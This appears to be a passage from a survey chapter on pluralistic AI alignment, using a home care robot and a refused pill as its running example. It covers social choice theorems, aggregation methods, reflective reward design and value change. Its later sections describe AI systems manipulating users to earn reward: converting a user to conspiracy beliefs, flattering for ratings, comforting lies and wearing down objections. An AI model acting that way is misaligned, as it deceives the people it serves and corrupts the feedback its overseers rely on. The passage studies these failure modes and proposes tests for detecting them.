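The alternative is to avoid comparing utilities and use only each person's ranking of the options. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this has a cost, and *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) applies his theorem to machine learning. With three or more options and a finite number of people, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

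- It accepts any set of complete, transitive individual rankings and always returns a complete, transitive ranking for the group.
- If everyone ranks $x$ above $y$, so does the group (the Pareto condition).
- How the group ranks $x$ against $y$ depends only on how each person ranks $x$ against $y$ (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- There is no dictator, meaning one person whose strict preferences the group always follows.

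Majority voting may not settle what the robot should do. Suppose the daughter ranks the options B, C, A and the nurse ranks them C, A, B. The woman ranks them A, B, C because she would rather have one phone call than an evening of reminders. Two of the three prefer B to C, two prefer C to A, and two prefer A to B, so whatever the robot does, a majority would prefer another option. Other voting rules avoid such cycles but can produce different winners. The 2024 paper gives an example in which the Borda count, instant run-off voting and a method called ranked pairs each choose a different winner from the same rankings.

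A robot's reward meets some of Arrow's conditions automatically. Because it assigns one number to each trajectory, it always gives a complete and transitive ranking. The method for combining people's preferences also has to accept any rankings, since the designer can't know in advance what people will say. Error-free comparison labels contain only the direction of each preference, which is all the information Arrow allows. But an ordinary pooled reward fails the independence condition because it follows the Borda count, so adding a third option can reverse the order of the other two.

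The theorem doesn't apply if the designer can measure how strongly people feel on a shared scale. It also doesn't rule out methods that work on a limited range of questions. If the only question is how long to wait before phoning, and everyone likes a time less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting produces no circles and settles on the median favourite. Reducing a dispute to a single number may be more useful to a care agency than a more sophisticated voting rule.

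### Harsanyi's theorem

Arrow's theorem is about rankings of certain outcomes. Harsanyi's theorem, which Pitis applied to objectives with different discount factors, also covers gambles and is more positive. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes it as the usual technical argument for having an AI system add up people's preferences. If each person's preferences and the system's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the system prefers one gamble to another whenever everyone does, then its utility function is a weighted sum of theirs:

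$$U(x) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(x)$$

up to a constant. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and choosing them brings back the problem of comparing people.

A robot that maximises expected return satisfies the axioms by construction, so the premise about the system holds. The premise about people is doubtful, because a thoughtful nurse may be unable to rank A against B. Harsanyi also assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. But the daughter may wrongly think that a missed dose is likely to put her mother in hospital, in which case even a unanimous preference may rest on a mistake.

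An ordinary pooled reward also fails the unanimity premise. If people label the three options without mistakes, B beats C, B beats A and C beats A, each with 60 per cent of the labels. By symmetry, the fitted reward for C is exactly halfway between those for A and B, so a fair toss between A and B has the same expected reward as C. But all ten people prefer the toss, because they expect 5 from it and 4 from C. Harsanyi's theorem therefore can't be used to defend reward learning as developers usually do it.

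The theorem also implies that a supporter of the worst-off rule must give up either unanimity or the independence axiom. If she judges the results after the toss, she prefers C to a gamble that everyone likes better, which violates unanimity. If she judges what people expect before the toss, she violates independence, as maximin over average returns does. Neither position is unreasonable, but Harsanyi's theorem doesn't support either one.

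### Voting over whole policies

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, apply voting to policies directly. They assume that the designer knows each person's reward function only up to its scale and zero point, which is all that watching someone's behaviour can reveal. Ranking every policy is impractical, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. They describe each policy instead by its occupancy, which is how often it visits each state and takes each action there. The occupancies of all possible policies form a solid shape $\mathcal{O}$ with flat sides. Person $i$'s score for policy $\pi$ is the share of that shape's volume that they like no better than $\pi$:

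$$F_i(\pi) = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\{x \in \mathcal{O} : \langle x, R_i \rangle \le J_i(\pi)\}}{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{O})}$$

Here $R_i$ is the person's reward function, $\langle x, R_i \rangle$ is the return they get from occupancy $x$, and $J_i(\pi)$ is their return from $\pi$. Doubling someone's rewards or adding a constant doesn't change the score.

In the medicine example, $\mathcal{O}$ is a triangle with A, B and C at its corners, and every other point is a random mixture of them. For both groups, C scores 29 per cent and the fair toss scores 65 per cent. B scores 100 per cent for the safety-minded and 0 for the autonomy-minded. The max-quantile rule, which maximises the lowest score, therefore chooses the fair toss. The Borda version, which adds up everyone's scores, chooses B with 60 per cent probability and A otherwise. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always scores at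 least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, for everyone.

The rules were tested in a simulation where an inspector can check one of five warehouses at a time. Each simulated person cares about certain warehouses, and each person's penalties are multiplied by a random factor. When five people each cared about a different warehouse, the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well, was 0.44 for the policy with the highest total reward, 0.29 for the worst-off rule and 0.02 for max-quantile. The geometric mean of people's returns, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.05, 0.22 and 0.54, respectively.

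The random factors made this a hard test for the total and the worst-off rule, which depend on the scale of the rewards. The comparison left out the obvious alternative of rescaling everyone's rewards to run from 0 to 1 and then adding them up, so it doesn't show that voting by volume is better.

Volume also depends on how the designer lists the actions. Suppose the designer lists calling the daughter's mobile and calling her landline as two separate actions. More of the possible policies now involve a call, so the safety-minded like a larger share of all policies and give the fair toss a lower score. Max-quantile then raises the probability of a call from 50 to about 65 per cent, though nobody's preferences have changed.

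### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, brought the worst-off rule into learning from human feedback. They first learn a reward model for each group, by alternating between assignment and refitting much as PREC does. They then train one policy to maximise

$$\min_u \Big( \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r_u(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big)$$

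where $r_u$ is the reward of group $u$ and the last term keeps the policy close to the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

In one test by Chakraborty and colleagues, most people wanted film reviews with a positive tone and a minority wanted short ones. A language model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews and ignored length. They also prove a lower bound on how much a group loses under a single reward. The bound is larger for groups that are smaller or have more distinctive preferences.

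When two groups want opposite things, any single policy lets one of them down, including a policy trained for the worst-off group. A better method could not remove this loss, although calling it an impossibility result, as they do, makes it sound as though one could. Their formula takes the minimum of the groups' expected rewards, so with a weak enough pull towards the starting model, the care robot would learn to toss a coin between A and B instead of choosing C. Comparison data also has no zero point, so the method could easily misjudge which group is worst off.

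### The moral parliament and voting agents

Similar problems arise for a single agent that is unsure which moral theory is right. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain, trade support on different issues, and vote.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, built working agents based on voting between moral theories. Each theory $i$ has a credence $C_i$, the degree of belief in it, and a function that scores actions and their outcomes. The credences can come from the designer or from a survey of stakeholders, so the method can also combine the views of groups of people. Ecoffet and Lehman tried two ways to make each theory's influence depend on its credence and not on the units of its scores.

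In Nash voting, a separate learning agent represents each theory and has a budget of votes for the whole episode. At every step, the agent votes for or against each action, which uses up part of its budget. The program multiplies each agent's votes by the credence assigned to its theory and takes the action with the highest total. Each agent learns to use its budget in the way that best serves its theory.

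In variance voting, the theories can't vote tactically. The program estimates $q_i(a)$, the future score that theory $i$ expects if the agent takes action $a$ now, and converts it into a vote:

$$v_i(a) = \frac{q_i(a) - m_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is the theory's average score over the available actions and $\sigma_i$ measures how much its scores typically vary between actions. The program multiplies each vote by the theory's credence, adds up the results and takes the action with the highest total.

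The tests were small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit $X$ people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. Utilitarianism counted everyone harmed, while deontology counted only harm that the agent caused. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence won however large $X$ was, because each theory used all its votes on its preferred action. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row and didn't know the second $X$ in advance, the theories saved some votes and the size of $X$ began to affect the outcome.

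Another test added a compromise:

| | Push a man onto the track | Divert towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is nearly the best action under utilitarianism and is not the worst under deontology. Nash voting almost never chose it, but variance voting did when the credences in the two theories were fairly close.

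Variance voting failed when the researchers added a "doomsday" action that scored −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. Neither theory would recommend this action, but it greatly increased the spread of utilitarianism's scores, and dividing by that spread weakened utilitarianism's vote on everything else. For a single decision with equal credences and $X$ drawn evenly from 1 to 10, the formula diverts the trolley if $X$ is more than about 6. Adding the doomsday action raises that threshold to about 32 people.

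Ecoffet and Lehman also considered picking a theory at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, and following it. This method never produces a compromise, even one that scores 99 out of 100 under both theories. Repeating the draw is also dangerous, because a theory with a credence of 0.1 per cent that favours a catastrophe has a 63 per cent chance of being picked at least once in 1,000 draws.

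Splitting a theory into versions can even increase its influence. Suppose casting $n$ votes uses $n^2$ of a theory's budget, and each theory's budget equals its credence. A theory with 40 per cent credence casts $\sqrt{0.4} = 0.63$ votes and loses to one with 60 per cent, which casts 0.77. If the smaller theory is split into two versions that agree about the case, each with 20 per cent, together they cast $2\sqrt{0.2} = 0.89$ votes and win. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence afterwards.

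These experiments were illustrations with one training run per variant, and they don't show how either method would work in a home. In the medicine example, both methods would choose B because the safety-minded group has the larger share and the two groups' utilities have the same spread.

These parliamentary methods aggregate views without deliberation. Nash voters change their tactics and Bostrom's delegates trade votes, but a theory's scores never change in response to a good argument for another theory. Similarly, if the daughter agrees to fewer phone calls in exchange for more reminders, she may still think that her mother is wrong about the calls.

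### Misreporting

Averaging people's ratings can reward lying, as the Borda count can. Suppose everyone rates the options from 0 to 10 and the robot chooses the one with the highest mean. If the autonomy-minded exaggerate by giving A a 10 and the other options 0, A's mean rises to 5.56 and B's falls to 4.44, so A wins. If the safety-minded then exaggerate too, B wins with a mean of 6 to A's 4. The ratings have then become a majority vote, and the robot can no longer use them to learn how strongly anyone feels.

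The worst-off rule rewards people for understating how much they value the options they like less. If the safety-minded say that A and C are both worth 0 to them, the rule picks B, their favourite, because it then has the highest minimum, at 2.6.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that if a voting rule has no element of chance and at least three options can win, then either one person is a dictator or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking. Alamdari and colleagues expect something similar to hold for votes over policies. They think manipulation would be difficult if the robot learns rewards from behaviour, because people would have to act against their own preferences in just the right way. That may be true of a complicated task, but someone at home could easily exaggerate their dislike of reminders by groaning at every one. Letting a randomly chosen person decide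 removes the incentive to lie, but it also rules out compromise.

### Who counts

Every method so far starts from a list of people whose values count. Suppose the woman is autonomy-minded, and her daughter and the nurse are safety-minded. If only the woman counts, the robot should choose A. If her daughter counts equally, A and B tie with a mean of 5. If the nurse counts equally too, B wins with a mean of 5.8 to A's 4.2. The choice of whom to include may therefore affect the outcome more than the choice of welfare function.

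In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) distinguishes the people a system acts for, such as its users, its designers and the company that owns it, from the people it affects. A system can have a well-specified objective, be easy to monitor and still serve one group at another's expense. For example, a care company that worries about being blamed for missed doses has its own reason to prefer B. LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a governance problem and that affected people need ways to contest decisions. For a home robot, this could mean that the woman can see whose answers set its policy and can object.

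Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, put the list of affected people into the reward itself. Their agent has its own task, and at the end of an episode it gets an extra reward for the state in which it leaves everyone else. In the version that distinguishes individuals, the reward for the final step is

$$\alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma \sum_i \alpha_i\, \mathbb{E}[V^{(i)}(s')]$$

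where $r_1$ is the reward for the agent's task and $V^{(i)}(s')$ is the return that person $i$ can expect from the final state $s'$ onward. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_i$ set how much each person counts.

In one example, an agent and Bob both want to reach an exit, and each loses 1 point per step. The shortest path crosses Alice's garden, and she loses 20 points whenever someone treads on her flowers. An agent that gives Alice's losses no weight walks through the garden. With a weight of 1, it goes around. With a weight of 10, it also builds a fence to keep Bob out, losing 50 points, because saving Alice 20 points is now worth 200 to it. Bob then has to take the longer path.

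Another version of the extra reward counts any loss compared with the starting state but gives no credit for gains. The robot then can't make up for harming one person by helping another, but a large enough reward for its own task could still outweigh the harm. This version would suit a cleaning robot in a shared kitchen better than the medicine example, where A and B each disappoint somebody.

The coefficients show how much the designer chose to count each person, but they don't justify that choice. The woman arguably deserves a larger coefficient than her neighbours, since the medicine and the privacy are hers.

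### Fair principles or the most welfare

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair. Even if a designer knew the true moral theory, reasonable people would still disagree with it, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on them. He makes the same objection to the moral parliament, because someone who has carefully decided how much credence to give each moral theory still has to justify the result to people with different credences. He also doubts that adding up preferences is enough, since preferences are often inconsistent and maximising their total satisfaction ignores how benefits are distributed.

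Gabriel suggests three sources of fair principles. One is what people already agree on for different reasons, as many do about human rights. Another is democratic discussion and voting. The third is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks these people would want AI to be safe, would probably want some human control over it, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off.

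The veil doesn't settle the medicine example, though. Someone behind it with a 60 per cent chance of being safety-minded gets the highest expected utility from B. Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to argue for maximising average utility. Someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst result chooses C instead, so the disagreement about welfare functions becomes one about how much risk to take behind the veil.

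The strongest argument for maximising welfare is that it gives an answer in every situation and takes account of how much people care, which agreed principles often don't do. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, among them avoiding harm and protecting privacy. These two conflict in the medicine example, where avoiding harm favours B and protecting privacy favours A. Gabriel acknowledges that agreement on such words can hide disagreement about what they mean.

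More specific principles can do better. One example is that the robot doesn't report a refusal to relatives unless the woman agreed beforehand. Her daughter could accept this rule as fair even if she would prefer a phone call, because she might want the same protection one day. If the woman hasn't agreed, the rule excludes B, and also C if its later call goes to the daughter. If that call goes to a nurse instead and the utilities stay the same, the robot still has to choose between A and C. The mean favours A by 4.52 to 4, but the worst-off rule favours C, and so does the geometric mean, by 4 to 3.95.

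## Reflection by one person, and how it differs from influence

Welfare functions and voting rules take people's preferences as given. But few people have had to decide whether a robot should phone a relative when someone refuses a pill, and they may form a preference only when asked, which psychologists call preference construction. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, cite Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic for the claim that people in new and complex situations construct their preferences instead of revealing ones they already had. They also cite Baruch Fischhoff for the claim that reflection helps people turn general values into definite preferences.

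### What a quick label measures

Christiano and colleagues' contractors took a few seconds over each comparison, which is long enough to see which of two backflips is better. But a quick answer about whether a robot should make a phone call may depend on what the clip happens to show. Suppose a resident compares the robot calling her daughter with it leaving after one reminder. If the clip ends on the untouched pill, she thinks of her health and prefers the call. If it ends with her daughter asking questions, she thinks of her privacy and prefers to be left alone.

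If 70 per cent of the clips end on the pill, the Bradley-Terry model gives the call a higher reward, by $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. If 30 per cent do, the call's reward is lower by the same amount. The model treats her answers as noisy readings of one fixed difference in reward. If she had a settled preference and sometimes pressed the wrong button, more labels would average out the slips. Here, more labels only give a more precise estimate of the share of clips that someone edited to end on the pill.

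A developer can check for this by asking the same question with different clips, since a settled preference should not change with the clip. Many answers will stay the same. For example, a woman who has taken the same heart drug for twenty years may know exactly how she feels about reminders, so a quick label from her is probably fine.

### Learning a reward from a conversation

Blair and colleagues' system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA), replaces most of the labelling with a conversation. The user names a value, such as respect, and the system learns which behaviour that user would call respectful. It therefore learns one person's grounding of one value, in these steps:

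1. The program sorts recorded trajectories into clusters of similar behaviour and picks the one nearest the centre of each cluster, so that a few examples cover a wide range.
2. The user says whether each example is respectful, and why.
3. A language model reads these explanations and guesses which features of the behaviour matter to the user. It also suggests features that the user hasn't mentioned.
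4. The user explains why each feature does or doesn't matter. If this changes their idea of respect, they return to step 2.
5. Once their idea is stable, the language model judges a second set of trajectories, and the user explains their view of the one it is least sure about. This repeats until the model's uncertainty falls below a set limit.
6. The language model then serves as the reward. It reads the whole conversation and a new trajectory, and classifies the trajectory as respectful or not.

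The uncertainty in step 5 comes from the probabilities that the model gives to two possible answers. If $p_1$ is the probability of "respectful" and $p_0$ that of "disrespectful", the uncertainty about trajectory $\tau$ is

$$U(\tau) = 1 - |p_1 - p_0|$$

Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.1, so the program would ask about the first trajectory.

In the medicine example, the woman might say that phoning her daughter is disrespectful. The model's guess is that she objects to the robot telling anyone at all, and its next question is whether it matters who finds out. She realises that she wouldn't mind the nurse knowing. Comparisons between calling the daughter and leaving would not have shown this, however many she made.

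However, the reward is 1 if $p_1$ is greater than $p_0$ and 0 otherwise, so a barely respectful evening gets the same reward as a very respectful one. Using $p_1$ itself wouldn't help much, because it measures the model's confidence, not how respectful the robot was. A designer who wants to weigh respect against safety would need another way to measure how much respect each option shows.

### Apples, rubbish and runaway cars

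Blair and colleagues tested IRDA with 21 people on respectful behaviour and with nine others on driving dilemmas. In the first study, four agents share a six-by-six grid of apples and rubbish, and each owns a quarter of it. One agent earns reward for picking apples and none for collecting rubbish, and participants judged whether it behaved respectfully. The second study used scenes from the Moral Machine, in which a self-driving car must stay on course or swerve, and either choice may harm someone.

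Each participant first talked with the system, going through each of its two loops at most once to save time. They then labelled 50 scenes, the same for everyone in that study. The main comparison was with an adapted version of an earlier method, which picked examples in the same way and collected explanations but had no reflective dialogue. The researchers also trained small neural networks on up to 30 labels from each person, either separately or pooled.

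| | Respect (21 people) | Driving (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between participants (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.336 | 0.460 |
| Overlap in the features they used | 0.357 | 0.464 |
| Accuracy of IRDA | 68% | 65% |
| Accuracy without reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Network for each person, 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| One pooled network, 30 labels per person | 48% | 77% |

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance, and 1 when they always agree. Accuracy in the respect study is the average of the accuracies for respectful and disrespectful scenes, so random guessing would average 50 per cent.

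People meant different things by respect. Twelve features came up in their conversations, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard or cleared rubbish before picking apples. One person used a single feature, three people used seven each, and only one pair of participants used the same set. The pooled network did no better than chance, even though it had 630 labels. If careless labelling alone had caused the low agreement, the network should have done well, because the mistakes would have averaged out. This is direct evidence against the assumption that everyone shares one grounding of respect, an assumption that the simulations by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues could not test.

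Reflective dialogue raised accuracy by 9 percentage points in the respect study, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 13. In the driving study the gain was 12 points, but with only nine people the interval ran from 4 to 27. It is less clear that reflection caused the gains, because the dialogue also gave the language model more text about each user than the comparison method did. Only seven people in the respect study, and one in the driving study, entered the loop for revising their definition. Blair and colleagues conclude that the method helps even people with fixed opinions to communicate them, which is useful but different from helping people work out what they value.

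On the driving dilemmas, an ordinary supervised network trained on one person's 30 labels reached 79 per cent, against 65 for IRDA. The network had an advantage because its input was a ready-made list of 26 numbers describing each scene, and no such list exists for a setting like someone's kitchen. When the networks worked from images, those trained on one person's labels reached only 67 per cent, while the one trained on pooled labels reached 77. Pooling therefore helped where the learning problem was hard and people mostly agreed.

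IRDA needed only four explained examples per person in the respect study and six in the driving study, but it didn't save time. The respect conversations took 16 minutes on average. At the speed people labelled scenes, 30 labels would take about eight. For driving, the figures were 18 minutes and seven, so labelling was both faster and more accurate there. (The labels did come from people who had just spent a quarter of an hour thinking about the question, and labels from people who hadn't might be worse.)

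The participants all came from the University of Waterloo in Canada and were between 18 and 39. The language model was GPT-3.5, now several generations old. A current model would probably interpret the scenes better, but it would also improve the comparison method, so the size of the gain over that method today is unknown. A reward that is wrong about a third of the scenes is not ready for medicine. The studies also didn't test what an agent would learn from these rewards, and consulting a language model about every trajectory would make training expensive. Blair and colleagues suggest that the model could write a reward as ordinary computer code, which would be cheaper to run but less flexible.

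### Dividing an option more finely

The woman who wouldn't mind the nurse knowing has learned something about her values and found a new option. London and Mohseni (2025) use decision theory to analyse such discoveries in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, and call the process value refinement. Their opening example is an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so each can have what they want once they stop treating the orange as one thing.

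In the formal model, a person splits an option $A$ into two more specific versions with utilities $u_1$ and $u_2$, which they don't know in advance. If they chose $A$ without looking closer, they would expect to end up with the first version with probability $q$. London and Mohseni assume that the current utility of $A$ equals the average the person expects to find:

$$U_0(A) = \mathbb{E}[\,q u_1 + (1-q) u_2\,]$$

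They call this the refinement reflection principle. It rules out expecting to rate an option more highly after reflection, because someone who expects that should raise their estimate now. If the principle holds and the two versions might differ in utility, splitting the best current option into them raises the expected utility of the best option available. This follows because the larger of two different numbers always exceeds their weighted average.

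Suppose the woman gives "remind me once and leave" a utility of 5. After leaving, the robot could stay away for the night or come back quietly in an hour to see whether she has taken the pill. She thinks there is an even chance that both versions are worth 5 to her, and an even chance that one is worth 7 and the other 3. With $q = 0.5$, the average is 5 either way. But she can choose the better version once she knows what each is worth, so the expected utility of her best option is $0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 7 = 6$.

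Reflection takes effort, and a robot that asks too many questions is a nuisance. London and Mohseni prove that if each further split takes the same effort and brings a smaller expected gain than the last, the person should keep splitting as long as the expected gain is at least as large as the effort. With expected gains of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and an effort of 0.3 per split, she should split twice, for a net gain of 0.9.

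Their result about conflicting values matters more for pluralism. Suppose the choice is between leaving the woman alone and phoning someone, and she first scores these options without thinking about who would get the call:

| Option | Safety | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 4 | 6 |
| Phone someone | 7 | 4 |
| Phone the daughter | 6 | 1 |
| Phone a nurse she has chosen | 8 | 7 |

The two specific calls are equally likely versions of "phone someone", so their scores average to that option's 7 and 4. The first two rows pose a dilemma because one option is safer and the other leaves her more control. After the split, phoning the nurse is better than every alternative on both values, so nobody has to weigh safety against autonomy.

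A dilemma would have remained if phoning the daughter had scored 8 for safety and 1 for autonomy, and phoning the nurse 6 and 7. The averages would be unchanged and phoning the nurse would still beat leaving her alone, but phoning the daughter would be safer, while phoning the nurse would be better for autonomy.

According to the theorem, refinement has a positive probability of resolving a dilemma in this way if the person assigns some probability to a range of outcomes in which one version beats every other option on both values. London and Mohseni call this condition mild because it fails only if the person is certain that no such version exists. However, the conclusion does little more than restate the condition, and the theorem doesn't show how large the probability is. In the original medicine example, leaving after one reminder scores 9 for autonomy and calling the daughter scores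 9 for safety, so a refined version of either would need to score at least 9 on both, which seems unlikely. Refinement is most promising when an option is vague, as robot actions often are. For example, an action listed as "call" doesn't specify who receives the call, when, or whether the robot mentions the pill.

London and Mohseni also limit their claim to people who are making their existing commitments more precise. They exclude experiences that change what a person cares about, so their theorem can't show that someone is better off after a robot has changed her values. The reflection principle does suggest one warning sign. If the woman can predict that an hour's talk with the robot will make her keener on phone calls, whatever she learns from it, she has a good reason to refuse.

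### When the robot changes the person

Five participants in the respect study revised or reconsidered their definitions after the language model suggested features they hadn't thought of. They may have changed their minds through their own reflection or through the model's influence.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a formal model for such cases. They extend the Markov decision process with a set of cognitive states $\theta$, which cover anything that affects how a person judges the robot's behaviour, including beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the robot's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the situation. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if

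$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing and $H$ is the number of steps. In words, the person's judgements would probably have developed differently without the robot.

By this definition, every reflective conversation that changes someone's mind is influence, and so is good teaching. We therefore can't distinguish reflection from manipulation by asking who caused the change. Avoiding all influence would also be wrong. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones, and a robot that preserved everyone's present opinions would prevent legitimate changes.

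Recording $\theta$ as part of the state gives the robot the person's current way of judging things, but someone still has to decide which judgement counts when the person's earlier and later judgements differ.

### The earlier self, the later self, or both

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for making that decision and find a flaw in each. One of their examples is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first he hates this and scores it −100. After one exposure he becomes a believer and scores it 100. If doing nothing counts as 0 and there are three steps, the totals are:

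| Whose judgement counts | Show conspiracies every time | Do nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob before the first step | −300 | 0 | Do nothing |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 0 | Show them |
| Bob after the last step | 300 | 0 | Show them |

The earlier self gives the sensible answer here, but not in the case of Derek, an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. If his assistant encourages him, he becomes a poet and hates it, scoring −10 at every step afterward. A system that follows only the earlier Derek's preferences will keep him writing poetry indefinitely. The standard also fails if the developer learns the reward at a bad time. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories, the system will keep showing him more, and will pull him back if he starts to doubt. A care robot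 that learned its reward in the month after a bad fall, when the woman wanted no visitors, might go on discouraging visitors long after she had recovered.

Judging by the later self has the opposite fault, because it approves any change that leaves the person pleased with the result. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant finds that soothing her worries about health produces more satisfaction than nagging her about vegetables, and Alice ends up eating fast food and feeling fine about it. The care robot could do the same by persuading the woman that missed doses don't matter. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences resembles this standard, since people rate an answer after it has affected them, so flattery can earn a higher rating.

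Blair and colleagues' studies also relied on the later self's judgement, because participants labelled the test scenes after the conversation. If talking with the language model had persuaded someone to care about rubbish, that person's labels would have reflected the new idea, and IRDA would have received credit for predicting a definition it had helped to create.

The system still converts Bob if it scores each step by his judgement at that moment, which seems fairer, but only when it plans at least three steps ahead. Over one or two steps, the loss at the first step outweighs or equals the gain. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in a simple class of cases, a system that plans far enough ahead will always choose to influence someone if their long-run average reward is higher after the influence than it could be without it.

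Giving an agent a short planning horizon does not reliably prevent unwanted influence. Some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks right away, and only an agent with a longer horizon would account for readers later losing trust in the source. A care robot that plans only for tonight has a reason to tell the woman a comforting lie about the pill, while one that plans for years has a reason to make her easier to please.

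The remaining standard requires both selves to endorse the policy. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if the person would judge it at least as good as doing nothing from every cognitive state they could reach. Among such policies, they would choose one that can't be improved for any of these selves without making it worse for another. This rule protects Bob because his earlier self objects to the conspiracies.

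But Carroll and colleagues also note that the same numbers can fit a different story. A woman might be afraid to go out after a fall. She scores the robot's encouragement to take short walks at −100 while she is afraid, and at 100 once she has regained her confidence. Her earlier self objects just as Bob's did, so the rule requires the robot to leave her indoors. The rule also compares every policy with doing nothing, which is an odd baseline for a robot whose inaction may mean a missed dose of medicine.

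The two stories have the same numbers, so we can't use the model to explain why the walks seem acceptable and the conspiracies don't. The changes came about differently. The woman went for walks and found she could manage, whereas Bob came to believe false things. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly express a preference about being influenced, and suggest letting people score the change from one cognitive state to another. A person could then object to being deceived even if they liked the result.

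Alice's case also complicates asking the woman in advance what should happen if she refuses her pill. In another version of the story, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order some. Both instructions are hers, so respect for her autonomy doesn't settle which one to follow. For the pill, it seems reasonable to follow the woman's advance instruction on the kind of evening she gave it for, such as when a fever has left her confused. If she calmly repeats the new instruction on another day, it should replace the old one.

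### Checking a conversation for influence

Researchers could fairly easily test whether a reflective dialogue influences people. They could have people label some scenes before and after the conversation, and choose at random which extra features the language model suggests. If people's definitions move towards whichever features the model mentioned, the conversation is influencing them. If similar people reach much the same definition after different suggestions, and still hold it a week later, it is more plausible that they worked it out for themselves.

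It also matters whether the system is rewarded for the outcome of the conversation. The language model in the IRDA studies could influence people by accident, but it had no incentive to, because it was not rewarded for the definition a user ended up with. A home robot that both held the conversation and earned reward according to the resulting definition would have an incentive to influence the woman, because the easiest way to score well on respect is to lead her to an undemanding idea of it. Developers should therefore not train the component that asks the questions on the reward that the answers produce.

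### A moving distribution over values

People's values also change without a robot's influence, and a change in behaviour need not be a change in values. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, give the example of an employee who cares about honesty but withholds information from a client during a negotiation because a manager asks. They argue that people make short-term compromises like this and tend to return to their values over time. A robot that revised its estimate of the employee's values after every action would wrongly conclude that the employee no longer cared about honesty.

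In the slides *Dynamic Value Spaces*, Soucar and Steen (2026) propose that a robot should hold a probability distribution over value systems and update it with experience. They prefer a distribution to a single list because values change over time and, even at one moment, depend on context and mood. They call the distribution the robot's "moral compass" and write it as $q_t(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is a value system and $t$ is time. Each action also has a distribution over the values it expresses. The robot picks actions by combining how well they do the task, how well they fit the compass and how much it would learn from the person's response. The person then gives a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the robot adjusts the compass.

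The slides estimate how much a response $y$ would teach the robot with Bayes' rule:

$$q_t^{(y,a)}(\theta) \propto q_t(\theta)\, \ell(y \mid \theta)$$

where $\ell(y \mid \theta)$ is the probability of that response to action $a$ from someone with value system $\theta$. Suppose the robot thinks the woman's weight on safety is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and that the weight is also her chance of approving a phone call. She gives a call a thumbs down. The three probabilities become 53, 33 and 13 per cent, and the expected weight falls from 0.5 to 0.38. If she objected only because she had a visitor, the robot has just mistaken a passing circumstance for a value. The actual update of the compass is more complicated and includes a term that is presumably meant to stop it moving too far at once.

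The slides report no experiment, and the formulas need correcting before anyone can run one. They measure fit with the Sinkhorn divergence, which is small when two distributions are similar, but the robot picks the action for which the divergence is large. As written, the robot would prefer actions that conflict with its compass, so a working version would have to reverse the sign.

Even with that corrected, the proposal has no rule for whose judgement should count. The compass follows whatever earns approval at the time, which is close to judging Bob as he is at each step. If the robot gradually wore down the woman's objections to phone calls, she would start giving the calls a thumbs-up, and the compass would record that she now cares more about safety.

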